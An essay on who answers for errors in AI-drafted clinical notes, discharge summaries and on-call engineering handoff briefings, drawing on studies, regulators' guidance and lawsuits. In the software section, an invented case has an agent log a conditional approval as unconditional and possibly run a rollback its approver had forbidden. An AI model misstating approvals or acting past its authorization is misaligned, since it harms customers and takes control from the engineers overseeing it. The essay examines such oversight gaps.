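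Repetition matters because people reasonably trust a fact more when several sources agree on it. Suppose a clinician examining a patient's hand has a 1 in 20 chance of recording the wrong splint. If three clinicians each examine the hand and write their own notes, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000. If two of them copy the first clinician's note instead, the chance is still 1 in 20, even though the record looks the same.

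An AI summary could make a copied error harder to spot. If a nurse and a second doctor both copy the line about the thumb spica, a language model summarizing the record will receive three documents by three authors that all agree. It may drop the authors and dates and leave a single unqualified sentence. The next doctor might then paste that sentence into a referral letter, which the next summary would draw on. Even if the original doctor corrected the first note, the copies would remain. Grattan and colleagues mention the concern that copied errors will spread through AI-assisted documentation, but their study measured copying by people, so applying it to AI summaries is an inference.

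Record systems may already hold the information needed to break this chain. The Portland hospital's system, made by Epic, logs whether each character in a note was typed, copied or filled in automatically, and the researchers used these logs to find the copied text. A summary tool with access to similar logs could treat three copies of a statement as one source and show the reader who wrote it first.

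The best evidence of whether the original note was accurate may no longer exist. O'Kane and colleagues explain that products differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it leaves the note as the only record of the conversation.

The same difficulty can affect the investigation of an error. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (Teo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 investigation reports that nursing supervisors at Singapore General Hospital drafted using an AI scribe with 75 that supervisors wrote in the usual way. The reports drafted with the scribe were more complete, perhaps partly because the drafts contained visible placeholders for missing information. But the supervisors who used the scribe had volunteered,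 and the researchers could not assess accuracy because the scribe kept no recording or transcript to compare with the reports.

### Discharge summaries in San Francisco

When a patient leaves hospital, the discharge summary is often the main handoff to the family doctor. Its author has to condense several days of notes, which may include errors that staff have copied from one day to the next.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two senior physicians reviewed the narrative part of the summaries, with two assigned to each, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it. They looked for inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, then rated the potential harm from 0 to 7. The analysis took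 place in July 2024, so the model was more than two years behind those in use in late 2026.

| Average rating or count | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm per error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm per summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

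The reviewers had no clear preference between the model's summaries and the physicians', even though the model's contained about 60 per cent more errors. A typical error by the model was no more dangerous than one by a physician, and six of the model's errors could cause permanent harm, compared with five of the physicians'. Because the model made more errors, its summaries were riskier overall, but the average risk was low for both.

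The model's summaries were easier to read but less complete. This is awkward for a family doctor, who reads the summary to find out what happened, whereas the study's reviewers were hospital physicians assigned to look for errors. The study did not follow patients after discharge, so the harm ratings are predictions.

The paper concludes that such summaries may be workable after human review. That seems reasonable, provided the reviewer knows the patient. A doctor who joined the team on the last day of the stay would have to rely on the same notes the model used.

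### Human notes are wrong too

Clinicians don't write perfect notes, so it would be unfair to hold AI scribes to that standard. In separate work on detecting omissions, Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for two research collections of consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their study of scribes used a different method, so these figures do not show that clinicians do worse than scribes. In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues found that a significant amount of important discussion on surgical ward rounds never reached the patients' notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which half of the patient problems discussed aloud went undocumented.

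Studies that scored AI and human notes by the same standard are more useful, and their results are mixed. The largest gap appeared in research led by the Veterans Health Administration, described in University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest difference was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

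The comparison was fairly even in one respect, because the clinicians and the scribes both had only the recordings. But clinicians may take more care with a note for a study than they would during a busy clinic. The recordings were also demanding. NEJM Clinician notes that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both people wore masks.

Other comparisons were closer:

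- A scribe vendor found hallucinations in 31 per cent of its own product's notes and in 20 per cent of physicians' notes for the same visits, as Fox and colleagues report in their study of scribes.
- In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 to 4.67 out of 5), while the scribe's were more thorough (4.56 to 3.94). The study had only 18 pairs of notes.
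- Clinicians reviewing summaries of simulated primary care records flagged 11 inaccuracies in those by AI and 12 in those by clinicians, according to *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*.

One of those 11 was an invented reason. The AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control, but the doctor had raised the dose because the patient was tolerating it well, and the repeat blood test had not yet happened. The dose was right, so a colleague checking the prescription would have found nothing wrong, but might still have treated the patient as if their diabetes were getting worse.

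These comparisons partly support the objection. A hospital that banned scribes would still have many errors in its notes, and perhaps more omissions in some clinics. But clinicians made fewer errors than AI in the San Francisco study and wrote better notes in the Veterans study, so a scribe's draft may be worse than what a clinician would have written.

Error rates also don't measure whether anyone can explain a note later. A doctor who signed a draft may never have thought about a particular sentence until a colleague phones to ask about it. A recording, which handwritten notes never came with, could settle the matter, but patients may not want clinics to keep one. In one study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 81.6 per cent of patients agreed to the use of a scribe after a brief explanation, but only 55.3 per cent agreed after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved.

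## Official guidance that holds the signing clinician responsible

Health authorities and regulators in several countries tell clinicians to check the drafts that AI scribes produce, because clinicians are responsible for a note once they approve it. This makes clear who answers for an error, but it closes an accountability gap only if that person could also have found the error and acted on it.

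### What 74 official documents have in common

*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) compares 74 English-language documents from regulators, government departments and health-system organisations. Only 13 deal directly with AI scribes or AI-generated clinical notes. The other 61 cover related subjects such as medical devices, privacy and AI in public services, and Atiku used them only where they plausibly affected how clinics adopt or use scribes.

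The search ended on 10 May 2026. Atiku left out vendors' material, academic articles and advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association, which have no regulatory authority over doctors. Some of those bodies may give more practical advice on how to check a note, so the gaps Atiku found could be narrower in practice.

Atiku read every document in full, labelled passages by subject, then reviewed the 714 labels and kept the 370 that a specific passage supported. Nobody else labelled the documents, so another researcher might have drawn different comparisons. The study covers only what the documents call for, not whether hospitals comply or whether notes improve.

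These documents all treat AI-generated text as a draft until a clinician reviews and approves it, a pattern Atiku calls "drafting fiction." As with a legal fiction, people agree to treat something as true because it helps them assign responsibility, so the term doesn't imply dishonesty.

Organisations use this convention for different purposes. A leaflet from the National Health Service (NHS) in North East London reassures patients that the scribe adds nothing directly to their record. Ontario's privacy commissioner wants software to flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. Ontario's approach is more useful for a handoff because it would stop a colleague from receiving an unreviewed draft by accident.

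The 13 documents about scribes agree most strongly that clinicians must check the drafts. They also warn about many kinds of error, and a Welsh health board gives the example of "does" becoming "does not". An NHS centre in south-west England found errors in summaries from every product it tested, and accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who has learned where a scribe tends to go wrong may therefore have to relearn this after an update.

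### How Australia and Manitoba word the duty to check

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care states in its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) that responsibility for the accuracy of an AI scribe's summary "remains with the clinician", who should check it for bias, hallucinations, missing information and excessive summarising. Its *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) covers AI tools more broadly.

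The College of Physicians & Surgeons of Manitoba (CPSM) regulates doctors in that Canadian province. CPSM's *Advice to the Profession* (2024) requires them to "verify and validate" AI-generated content and not to rely on it as the only or final source of information.

| Question | Australian commission | CPSM |
|---|---|---|
| When should the clinician check? | Ideally during or at the end of the consultation | Before the text enters the record |
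| What must the clinician ensure? | That records are accurate and complete for anyone who will act on them | That content is accurate and complete, and the record reflects the doctor's own involvement in care |
| Should the record mention AI? | Yes | Yes |
| What happens to the recording? | Destroy or de-identify personal information once nobody needs it | Assume that the full recording or transcript must stay in the record |

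The second row matters most for handoffs. CPSM takes the phrase about the doctor's own involvement from its existing standard on patient records. The phrase suits a consultation note, because the doctor was there and can compare the draft with what they remember. A doctor who signs an AI summary of five days of colleagues' notes may have been involved for only one of those days, so the phrase suits that summary much less well.

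The Australian guide explicitly makes the signer responsible for records that colleagues and patients may rely on "now and into the future". This covers later readers, but it is a lot to ask of the signer, because a doctor can check whether a note is true but can't foresee everything a colleague might need from it next month.

Neither organisation specifies how doctors should check the draft. A doctor might compare it with their memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's chart, and each comparison would catch different errors. Atiku found the same vagueness in the other guidance on scribes.

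Manitoba's advice to keep the recording may be hard to follow. Atiku reports that Shared Health Manitoba, the provincial health organisation, tells users to set their scribes to keep data for 30 days. If a complaint arrives in the third month, the software could already have deleted the recording that the college wanted the doctor to keep, unless the practice saved a copy elsewhere.

### Why regulators hold the signer responsible

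Doctors Manitoba, which represents the province's physicians, argues that doctors are responsible for their documentation whether they drafted it themselves or had help from another person or an AI scribe. Doctors have long signed letters that someone else typed from dictation, and a doctor who signed one without reading it could hardly put all the blame on the typist.

Without a rule holding the signing doctor responsible, the doctor could blame the software company, the company could blame the hospital's settings, and the hospital could reply that the doctor should have read the draft. Naming one person in advance keeps each party from shifting blame to the next, and it gives the doctor a reason to read the draft carefully.

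Regulators can apply the rule immediately because it relies on existing duties. Ahpra, which regulates Australian health practitioners, explains how existing codes of conduct apply to AI in *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*. Practitioners must check the records an AI scribe creates, and they must still apply human judgement even when the device regulator has approved a tool. A patient harmed by a false note therefore doesn't have to wait for lawmakers to decide what kind of product a scribe is.

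Holding the signing clinician responsible also lets patients know whom to ask. Under the Australian guide, clinicians should be ready to explain that they review AI output and remain responsible for the final record. A patient would have much more trouble getting an answer from the scribe company. Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, points out that the main contract is between that company and the healthcare provider, and that patients see very little of it.

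These are good reasons, and they are most convincing when a doctor signs a note about a conversation they have just had. They become weaker the further the signer is from the events the text describes.

### Oversight asymmetry

The rule assumes that the signer can recognise an error, has time to look for it and has the authority to fix it. Atiku and colleagues developed the idea of oversight asymmetry to test such assumptions for a particular person and a particular check. It has five elements:

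- **Responsibility:** what the reviewer has to check.
- **Demand:** how much effort the check takes.
- **Knowledge:** whether the reviewer can reach the records and background information needed to judge the text.
- **Time:** whether the reviewer has enough of it in practice.
- **Authority:** whether a problem the reviewer finds can lead to a change, either in this document or in the system that produced it.

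Oversight asymmetry exists when a reviewer lacks the knowledge, time or authority to detect, correct or escalate a problem. Lacking one of these can be enough. An AI error doesn't prove asymmetry, and neither does heavy responsibility if the reviewer has what they need to meet it.

The elements don't produce a score, so managers and staff could still disagree about whether ten spare minutes are enough. But a hospital can ask these questions before it turns on a new tool, whereas the moral crumple zone describes who gets blamed after a failure.

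In the blood-thinner case, the night doctor may not have time to check the summary, and the day doctor does not know enough to check it. Requiring either doctor to sign the summary would not solve these problems.

The evidence that AI drafts leave clinicians with checking to do is thin. Atiku and colleagues analysed 64 public Reddit threads from 2021 to April 2026, containing 2,848 comments and replies. They later concluded that 15 of the threads should not have been included, leaving 49 that contributed to the findings. Only seven threads concerned AI documentation and communication, and four of those were the main evidence, or "anchor threads", for the claim.

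The researchers set out to study AI-assisted discharge documents for newborn babies but found almost no threads that discussed all of those subjects together, so they widened the question before they began coding. Most of the remaining threads were about discharge without AI, and nobody observed an AI-assisted neonatal discharge. The researchers also could not confirm that people who described themselves as nurses or doctors really were.

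The threads can therefore show what kinds of problems people describe, but not how often those problems happen. Atiku and colleagues present oversight asymmetry as a theory for others to test in working hospitals.

### A discharge summary with no reasons in it

One of the four anchor threads began with a clinician in inpatient rehabilitation who had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. It was well written, but the clinician didn't find it informative. It listed the medicines the hospital had started but didn't explain why doctors had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers or a particular dose of an anti-seizure drug. It also left unclear whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose.

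The clinician already had the medication record, which showed what the patient had received. The summary left out why the hospital gave the drug, which makes the next decision difficult. Reducing the drug could be dangerous if the patient had a seizure, but if it was only a precaution, continuing it for months could expose the patient to side effects for no benefit.

A hospital doctor reviewing the same summary might not have noticed anything missing, because someone who knows why a patient is taking a drug can supply the reason from memory while reading. The rehabilitation clinician noticed the gap immediately but couldn't fill it without contacting the hospital. The receiver was a better judge of whether the summary was useful, although the sender was a better source of the missing facts. A signature from the sender would not have added the receiver's judgment to the review.

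Others in the AI threads were more positive. One clinician, who always read and checked the summaries and added missing details, estimated that the tool at least halved the time the work took. Several people said that links from each statement to its source were what made a summary tool useful. Checking can be manageable, at least when the reader can find the source quickly and the answer is in it.

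These accounts, and the evidence that physicians miss many planted errors, suggest that the signer's knowledge varies too much between documents for the rule to assume it.

### Where the time to check would come from

Official guidance seldom states how long a proper review should take or how a clinic should make time for it. Atiku recommends that future guidance set a reasonable standard for checking and that hospitals plan for review time before they adopt a scribe.

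The Australian health department estimated in an April 2026 document that saving GPs ten minutes of administration a day would be equivalent to about 4.3 million extra consultations a year. In the same document, described in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety*, the department acknowledged that quality assurance relies on clinicians reviewing what digital scribes produce.

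The health system can't spend those ten minutes on both. For a GP who sees 25 patients a day, that is 24 seconds per patient, so checking each note for an extra half-minute would use up the entire saving. The department also reported that some suppliers advertise 30 per cent more revenue with no extra hours, which would leave even less time to check.

Doctors on Reddit worried about the same thing. One predicted that if AI saved any time, administrators would increase the number of cases. Another expected managers to demand more speed because the AI had done the work, even though clinicians would still have to check everything. But Atiku and colleagues had no first-hand account of AI increasing a caseload.

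Healthed's opinion piece *Four in 10 doctors use AI scribes, and some advocates are worried* argues that meticulous checking would probably wipe out the promised productivity gains, while skipping it would fill the health system with unreliable data. This probably overstates the dilemma, since the clinician who halved the time spent on summaries also checked them carefully. But a hospital can't know whether checking would cancel out its own gains until it measures how long a good check takes.

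### Fixing one note and fixing the software

Clinicians can usually edit a draft or delete it and write their own. Atiku and colleagues distinguish this authority over a single document from authority over the system, which is the power to fix a recurring fault, change staffing or stop using the tool. A doctor who removes the same invented sentence from 40 notes has used only authority over documents, so the software will keep producing the sentence.

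The Australian guide asks clinicians to report near misses and harm within their organisation and lists outside bodies that can take complaints. CPSM wants practices to have a process for identifying, reporting and addressing concerns, including ways to raise them with vendors. But a reporting process doesn't guarantee a response. Atiku and colleagues propose that reports go to a named person with a duty to respond, and that repeated reports be considered in deciding whether to keep using the tool.

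A Reddit thread unrelated to AI shows the limits of a signature most clearly. The poster described a baby's discharge from neonatal intensive care that another department approved, although nurses and physicians considered it unsafe. Refusing to sign the paperwork was the only power the form gave the nurses, and all of them refused, but the nurse manager completed it and the discharge went ahead.

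In another thread, a nurse practitioner was sometimes the only clinician to see a patient that day, but a senior doctor had to review every discharge immediately before the patient left. Atiku and colleagues consider this workable oversight because the nurse practitioner could always take concerns to someone. By the same reasoning, a junior doctor could reasonably sign AI summaries if a senior colleague were available to settle doubts and had the power to stop using the software.

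### What the guidance says to the next clinician

The guidance mentions later readers mainly as a reason for the signer to take care. The Australian scenario warns that AI-generated information may reach other clinicians and organisations, and Ontario's commissioner warns that errors can spread if nobody corrects them. But neither the Australian documents nor the Manitoban advice explains what a doctor taking over a patient should do with AI-written text that a colleague has signed.

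The incoming doctor may also be accountable for a false line in an AI summary that a colleague signed. The Australian guide asks clinicians to recognise their accountability for all AI outputs that "inform a clinical decision". Taken literally, that wording covers a day doctor who orders a drug because of the summary, so both doctors would be accountable for the false line. The commission may, however, have been thinking only of the person using the tool.

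Incoming doctors should answer for their own judgement, for example when they order a risky drug without looking at the patient. But if they had to verify every signed note from scratch, signatures would be of little use to them. Atiku's 17 labels cover subjects such as consent, training and incident reporting, but none is specifically about the clinician who receives the text. The analysis therefore can't show whether the other documents deal with that clinician any better.

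Official guidance in Australia and Manitoba says the record should show that AI was involved. A label may make a reader more cautious, but the reader still can't tell what the signer checked. "AI draft, medicines checked against the chart" would be more helpful, because the next doctor could concentrate on the rest of the draft.

### What hospitals and vendors must do

The guidance also places duties on organisations and manufacturers. NHS England tells organisations that adopt AI scribes to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, assess privacy risks and monitor the product. NHS Scotland requires one safety assessment from the manufacturer and another from the organisation using the product. Ontario tells healthcare providers to ask vendors how they trained and tested their models, and to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in high-risk settings, since healthcare is usually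 a high-risk setting.

The Victorian Department of Health (2025) wrote a minimum standard for AI scribes so that each health service in the Australian state would not need to write its own.

Most of these duties concern choosing and approving a product. They can keep a bad scribe out of a hospital, but they don't help a doctor notice that today's note has lost the word "not". Atiku also found that the guidance on scribes rarely specifies when someone must report an omission or a repeated correction as an incident. A hospital could therefore complete all the required paperwork and still have no agreed error rate at which it would stop using the product.

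Countries disagree about whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device, which partly determines how much its vendor has to prove. NHS England considers software that summarises a consultation likely to be a device. In Australia, a scribe is one if it produces a diagnosis or treatment that the practitioner has not stated. CPSM understood in 2024 that scribes were usually not devices. The same product could therefore be regulated as a device in England but not in Manitoba, though the doctor has to check the note in both places.

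Australia's health department warned in its April document that many AI products, including scribes, have "little oversight". The country's device regulator was reviewing scribes when The Medical Republic published its report.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more detailed about human oversight. As Atiku and colleagues summarise it, people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must understand its capabilities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias and be able to interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or interrupt the system where appropriate.

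This covers knowledge and authority better than an instruction to check the draft does. But none of these requirements sets a minimum time for review. Being able to override one output also doesn't mean being able to get a recurring fault fixed.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and writing clinical text doesn't by itself make a tool high-risk. A documentation tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks certain devices before they go on sale. Many scribes and handoff tools may therefore fall outside the article, even though a mistake in one of their summaries could lead to a patient being given the wrong drug.

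The article also doesn't apply to these tools yet. The law firm Cooley reports that a regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Cobalt, another law firm, reports that the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. A hospital that buys a covered tool in late 2026 could use it for more than a year and a half before the requirement applies.

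### Lawsuits over AI-written records

Patients have begun to sue over AI scribes, but the best-known cases are about consent to recording rather than mistakes in notes. In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego. The Becker's article *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports his claim that a clinic recorded his July appointment without permission, using a scribe made by Abridge. He says he found out when he read the clinic's notes from the visit.

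The complaint also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Sharp told a reporter that it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax. In April 2026, patients brought a similar case against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the Sharp case as still open. All of these claims are allegations, not court findings.

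The allegation about false consent, if true, would be a hard test for signer responsibility. Suppose software had inserted the same sentence about consent into thousands of notes. Each clinician would be responsible for the notes they signed, and should have noticed if no conversation about consent took place. But only the health system or the vendor could have seen the pattern and removed the sentence everywhere.

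Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes another dispute, a patient's legal fight to obtain the AI-enabled recording of a telehealth visit. Without a recording, a patient may have no way to prove that a note is wrong.

Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that mistakes by AI scribes are hard to detect and could lead to medical errors and lawsuits. The consent lawsuits are unlikely to settle how a court would divide liability for such an error among a doctor who signed a false line, a colleague who acted on it and a company whose software wrote it.

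## Software on-call: AI briefings for the incoming engineer

Some software companies now use AI agents that can restart a server or undo a release on their own, whereas a clinical note affects a patient only through the people who read it. An agent may still be working when the engineer supervising it goes home, so the incoming engineer needs to know what has broken, what the agent is about to do and who gave it permission.

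### What on-call engineers do

Online services run day and night, so companies keep a rota of engineers who must respond when something breaks. Monitoring software sends an alert to the on-call engineer's phone or pager when, for example, errors rise sharply. Many alerts are false alarms. If the problem is real and threatens the service, the team declares an incident and one person takes charge.

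Google's *Managing Incidents* calls this person the incident commander. The commander assigns the work and keeps a running document of what has happened, while others repair the system. To show why the role is needed, the chapter describes an invented outage with nobody in command. One engineer applies his own fix without telling the colleague leading the repair, and makes the outage far worse.

Incidents often outlast a shift. Some companies spread their engineers across time zones so that each team works in daylight, an arrangement known as "follow the sun". A team in London might pass an unresolved outage to a team in San Francisco, which passes it to one in Singapore eight hours later.

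### Handing over command out loud

Google wants incident commanders to hand over to someone at another location by phone or video call. The outgoing commander says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the line until the other person firmly acknowledges it. Everyone else working on the incident also needs to be told. In Google's example of a well-run outage response, the commander starts looking for replacements at 5 p.m., the team holds a short call at 5.45, and a sister office takes over at 6.

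The software company GitLab has similar rules. Its *Handoffs and Continuity* defines a handoff as a formal transfer of on-call responsibility and recommends a live conversation of 15 to 20 minutes. The next engineer confirms having the information, and the outgoing engineer stays near a laptop for another half-hour. GitLab's *Incident Management* allows each incident only one owner at a time, and only the owner can declare it resolved. GitLab's *Incident Roles* requires the incident manager to hand over to the next one if a major incident runs past the end of a shift.

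Unlike the "Confirm" button in Taipei, these rules require a response from the incoming worker. But someone can accept responsibility without receiving all the information. GitLab's own guide unintentionally includes an example. It first describes a memory problem in detail, with an instruction to escalate to Marcus if it gets worse. The shorter sample message at the end omits Marcus and reduces a warning to watch two named database metrics for the next hour to "monitor metrics closely". The incidents are invented, and whoever shortened the text was presumably not under the pressure of an outage.

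In *Passing the Baton*, Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026) interviewed six people who respond to cyberattacks and hand over investigations between shifts. One said that a fact noted at 9 a.m. might have changed by 9.30. Another said that after three days and nights, an incoming team would have six handovers to read, and a participant had seen people start to ignore the older ones. Participants also wanted to know why colleagues had reached their conclusions. None of the six had experience of follow-the-sun handoffs, and the study did not examine AI.

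### Tools that write and tools that act

The review *LLM4Log* (2026) lists on-call handoff as a common use for AI summaries of logs, which are software's records of its own activity. PagerDuty's *On-Call Handoff* describes an assistant that gathers open incidents and their notes, then drafts a briefing for the outgoing engineer to paste into the team's chat. The assistant can read these records but not change them. Google also has agents that write handoff documents during incidents, according to Malesevic and Heiser's blog post *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running).

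A briefing tool can do some of its work without a language model. GitLab's *On-call handover* describes a command that copies the engineers' names and the lists of incidents into the handover. The outgoing engineer still decides which events to mention.

Other tools investigate the problem. The agent in Microsoft's *Automate Incident Response* acknowledges an alert, collects evidence and keeps its reasoning in a thread that colleagues can open from a link. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes a similar agent that can pass its investigation log to a support engineer. A thread or log gives an incoming engineer much more to check than a finished summary does. However, because an agent can acknowledge alerts, the engineer can no longer assume that a person has seen an acknowledged alert.

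Some of these agents can also carry out repairs. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a Review mode and an Autonomous mode. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for a person to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on live services, but lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed to keep working until the underlying cause is fixed.

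The incoming engineer can check a briefing for errors before acting on it, but an agent that makes repairs can change the service while the engineer is still reading. *AI in SRE*, a longer Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent called AI Operator that repairs minor incidents alone but needs a person's approval for critical operations. After each repair it waits a set time, and if the problem persists, it investigates again and plans another repair. If the first repair happens at 5.50 and the shift ends at 6, the request to approve the second could go to an engineer who never saw the first.

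When AI Operator can't resolve an incident, it posts its whole investigation for the engineer who takes over. The paper describes no such step for a shift change, when the agent is still working on the incident but its supervisor is leaving. Google's engineers can, however, use a "red button" to pause the agents' actions across the company.

The incident researcher Beth Adele Long would avoid the problem by giving AI read-only access during incidents. In Salter (2026), *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, she argues that any write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous.

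### A rollback approved on one condition

In this invented case, Priya is on call in London when a payments service starts failing for some customers. An AI agent proposes rolling the software back to its previous version. The current version went live at two that afternoon and stores payments in a new format, so Priya worries that the old version can't read them. At 4.40 she writes in the incident notes, "Rollback approved, but only once the database team confirms the old version can read today's payments." Two minutes later the agent adds, "Rollback approved by Priya. Ready to run."

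Tom takes over at five o'clock, which is nine in the morning in San Francisco. He reads in his AI briefing that Priya has approved the rollback and that it hasn't run yet. Customers are still complaining. Tom assumes she ran out of time and tells the agent to run it. The old version can't read the afternoon's payments, so it treats them as unpaid and charges hundreds of customers again.

The model that wrote the briefing may never have received the condition. One of PagerDuty's sample prompts covers only the last note on each open incident, and in this case the agent wrote that note, so even a perfect summary of it could leave out the condition. A form with only two buttons would cause a similar problem. Microsoft's example of a proposed action offers "Approve" and "Deny", so an engineer who wants to approve with a condition has to write the condition somewhere else.

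The mistake could also happen without Tom. Suppose compaction shortens the agent's history and keeps Priya's approval but drops her condition. The agent runs the rollback at 5.10, before Tom has finished reading. The record then shows Priya's name beside an action she had forbidden in those circumstances.

If Tom orders the rollback, he owns it, because he accepted the incident and under GitLab's rule it has no other owner. Priya is still accountable for her own decision and for whether she told him about the condition. The accountability gap is that Tom has to answer for an error Priya could have prevented with one sentence. Whoever set up the briefing to read only the last note also contributed to the error, and could have found the fault by testing the tool on old incidents.

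It is less clear who is responsible if the agent acts at 5.10. Tom is in charge but hasn't decided anything, and Priya's approval doesn't cover a rollback that the database team never confirmed was safe. It is probably fairest to make the company explain why its software let Priya's approval stay in force after her shift ended.

Tom could find the condition in a minute by opening the full notes, or by messaging Priya while she is still near her laptop, but the briefing gives him no reason to do either. Even if he found it, he might not have permission to act on it. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* recommends a role for first responders that lets them read threads and request actions, but only an administrator can approve an action or shut down the agent. Tom could ask the agent in chat to wait, but he might have to wake a manager to be sure it did. One of Kent and colleagues' participants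 described a similar problem without AI, in which a team handed over tasks that the next analysts had no permission to do.

Priya and Tom could close the gap by handing over the rollback explicitly, as well as the outage:

1. Priya pauses the agent so that nothing changes while they talk.
2. She tells Tom that the rollback is waiting, repeats her condition, and says that the database team hasn't replied.
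3. Tom says it back in his own words and confirms that he now owns both the incident and the decision about the rollback.
4. Priya's approval expires, so the agent must ask Tom for a new one before it can run the rollback.
5. They tell the database team to send its answer to Tom. Otherwise it might go to Priya, who is on her way home.

Some software would help with the third step. *Async on-call handoff template* (Wentworth, 2026) describes a command that transfers roles in the incident's chat channel, and recommends that the incoming engineer accept the pager in writing. This would record that Tom is in charge, but not whether he knows about the condition.

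The fourth step may make customers wait longer for a repair if every approval expires at the end of a shift. A team could let the agent finish something harmless and easy to reverse, such as restarting one server, and require a new approval for anything riskier. If a risky repair is already under way at 4.58, Priya should probably stay until it finishes. Kent and colleagues list 21 handoff strategies that earlier researchers observed in places such as NASA's mission control and Canadian nuclear plants. One is to delay transferring responsibility when the situation may be unstable.

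One of their participants suggested notes that would reappear in every later handover until someone removed them. Such a note would suit a condition like Priya's, which could otherwise be lost at the next shift change even if Tom heard it.

### A stale setup at Mercedes-Benz

A software company owned by Mercedes-Benz has used AI agents in real incidents. In *Shift-AI*, Aires explains that the agents investigate first, comparing recent releases, logs and past incidents, then give engineers a ranked list of possible causes with evidence. This saves engineers from searching through many screens under pressure. In one case, a container kept restarting, and an agent linked it to the relevant application logs much faster than a person would have.

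In another case, an agent investigated the wrong service. The fault was in a second service that the first had recently begun to depend on. Nobody had added this dependency to the information the agent could use, so it produced a plausible analysis of the first service. The agent could not detect that its information was out of date.

Aires also warns about overconfidence when the stakes are high. The article recommends that agents state their confidence in each possible cause, look for missing information, and link important claims to data. Engineers should update the agent's instructions and information after incidents, much as they update code.

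The team divides an incident into three phases: finding the cause, limiting the damage and resolving the problem. Agents can help within a phase, but a person decides whether to move to the next. A named person must also be accountable for the agent's output. So far the team has used agents mainly to find causes, and it plans to let them do more only as it comes to trust them. Aires finds the same gradual approach in Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*.

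Aires describes one team's experience and reports no error rates, and none of the examples takes place at a shift change. But a stale setup could plausibly do more harm during a handoff. An outgoing engineer who helped add the new dependency last week might see at once that the agent has overlooked it, while the incoming engineer on another continent may have the same outdated picture as the agent.

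Checkpoints between phases wouldn't have helped Priya and Tom, because a person approved the rollback before it happened. A shift can end in the middle of a phase, or between an approval and the action it permits, so teams that use such checkpoints would need to add one at the shift change.

It would also be sensible to recheck the suspected cause at that point. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds language models extremely good at reading logs but prone to confusing correlation with causation (Palcuie, 2026, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*). If errors began soon after a release, the next engineer might read in the briefing that the release caused them, and a rollback would then look like the obvious fix.

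### How little anyone has measured

Evidence on AI briefings at on-call handoffs is scarce. Malesevic and Heiser report no results for Google's handoff documents. Wentworth, a marketing executive at a company that sells incident software, points out that the evidence for structured handoffs is strongest outside software, and cites the I-PASS hospital study.

The closest thing to a direct test is a single task in *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *AutoDataBench* studies whether agents can write good training tasks for other models, and one agent invented an on-call handoff in a simulated workplace. The model being tested had to read the night's alert emails and post a list of critical incidents still open at 7 a.m., leaving out any that a later email had closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in two of six attempts.

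Luo and colleagues wanted tasks of middling difficulty and accepted only those that the model solved between one and four times out of six, so the result does not mean it would fail two-thirds of real handoffs. The result does show that a fairly recent model could get a short list wrong even when the instructions explained how to decide which incidents were open. No engineer used the list to take over a shift, so the exercise doesn't show whether one would have noticed the mistakes.

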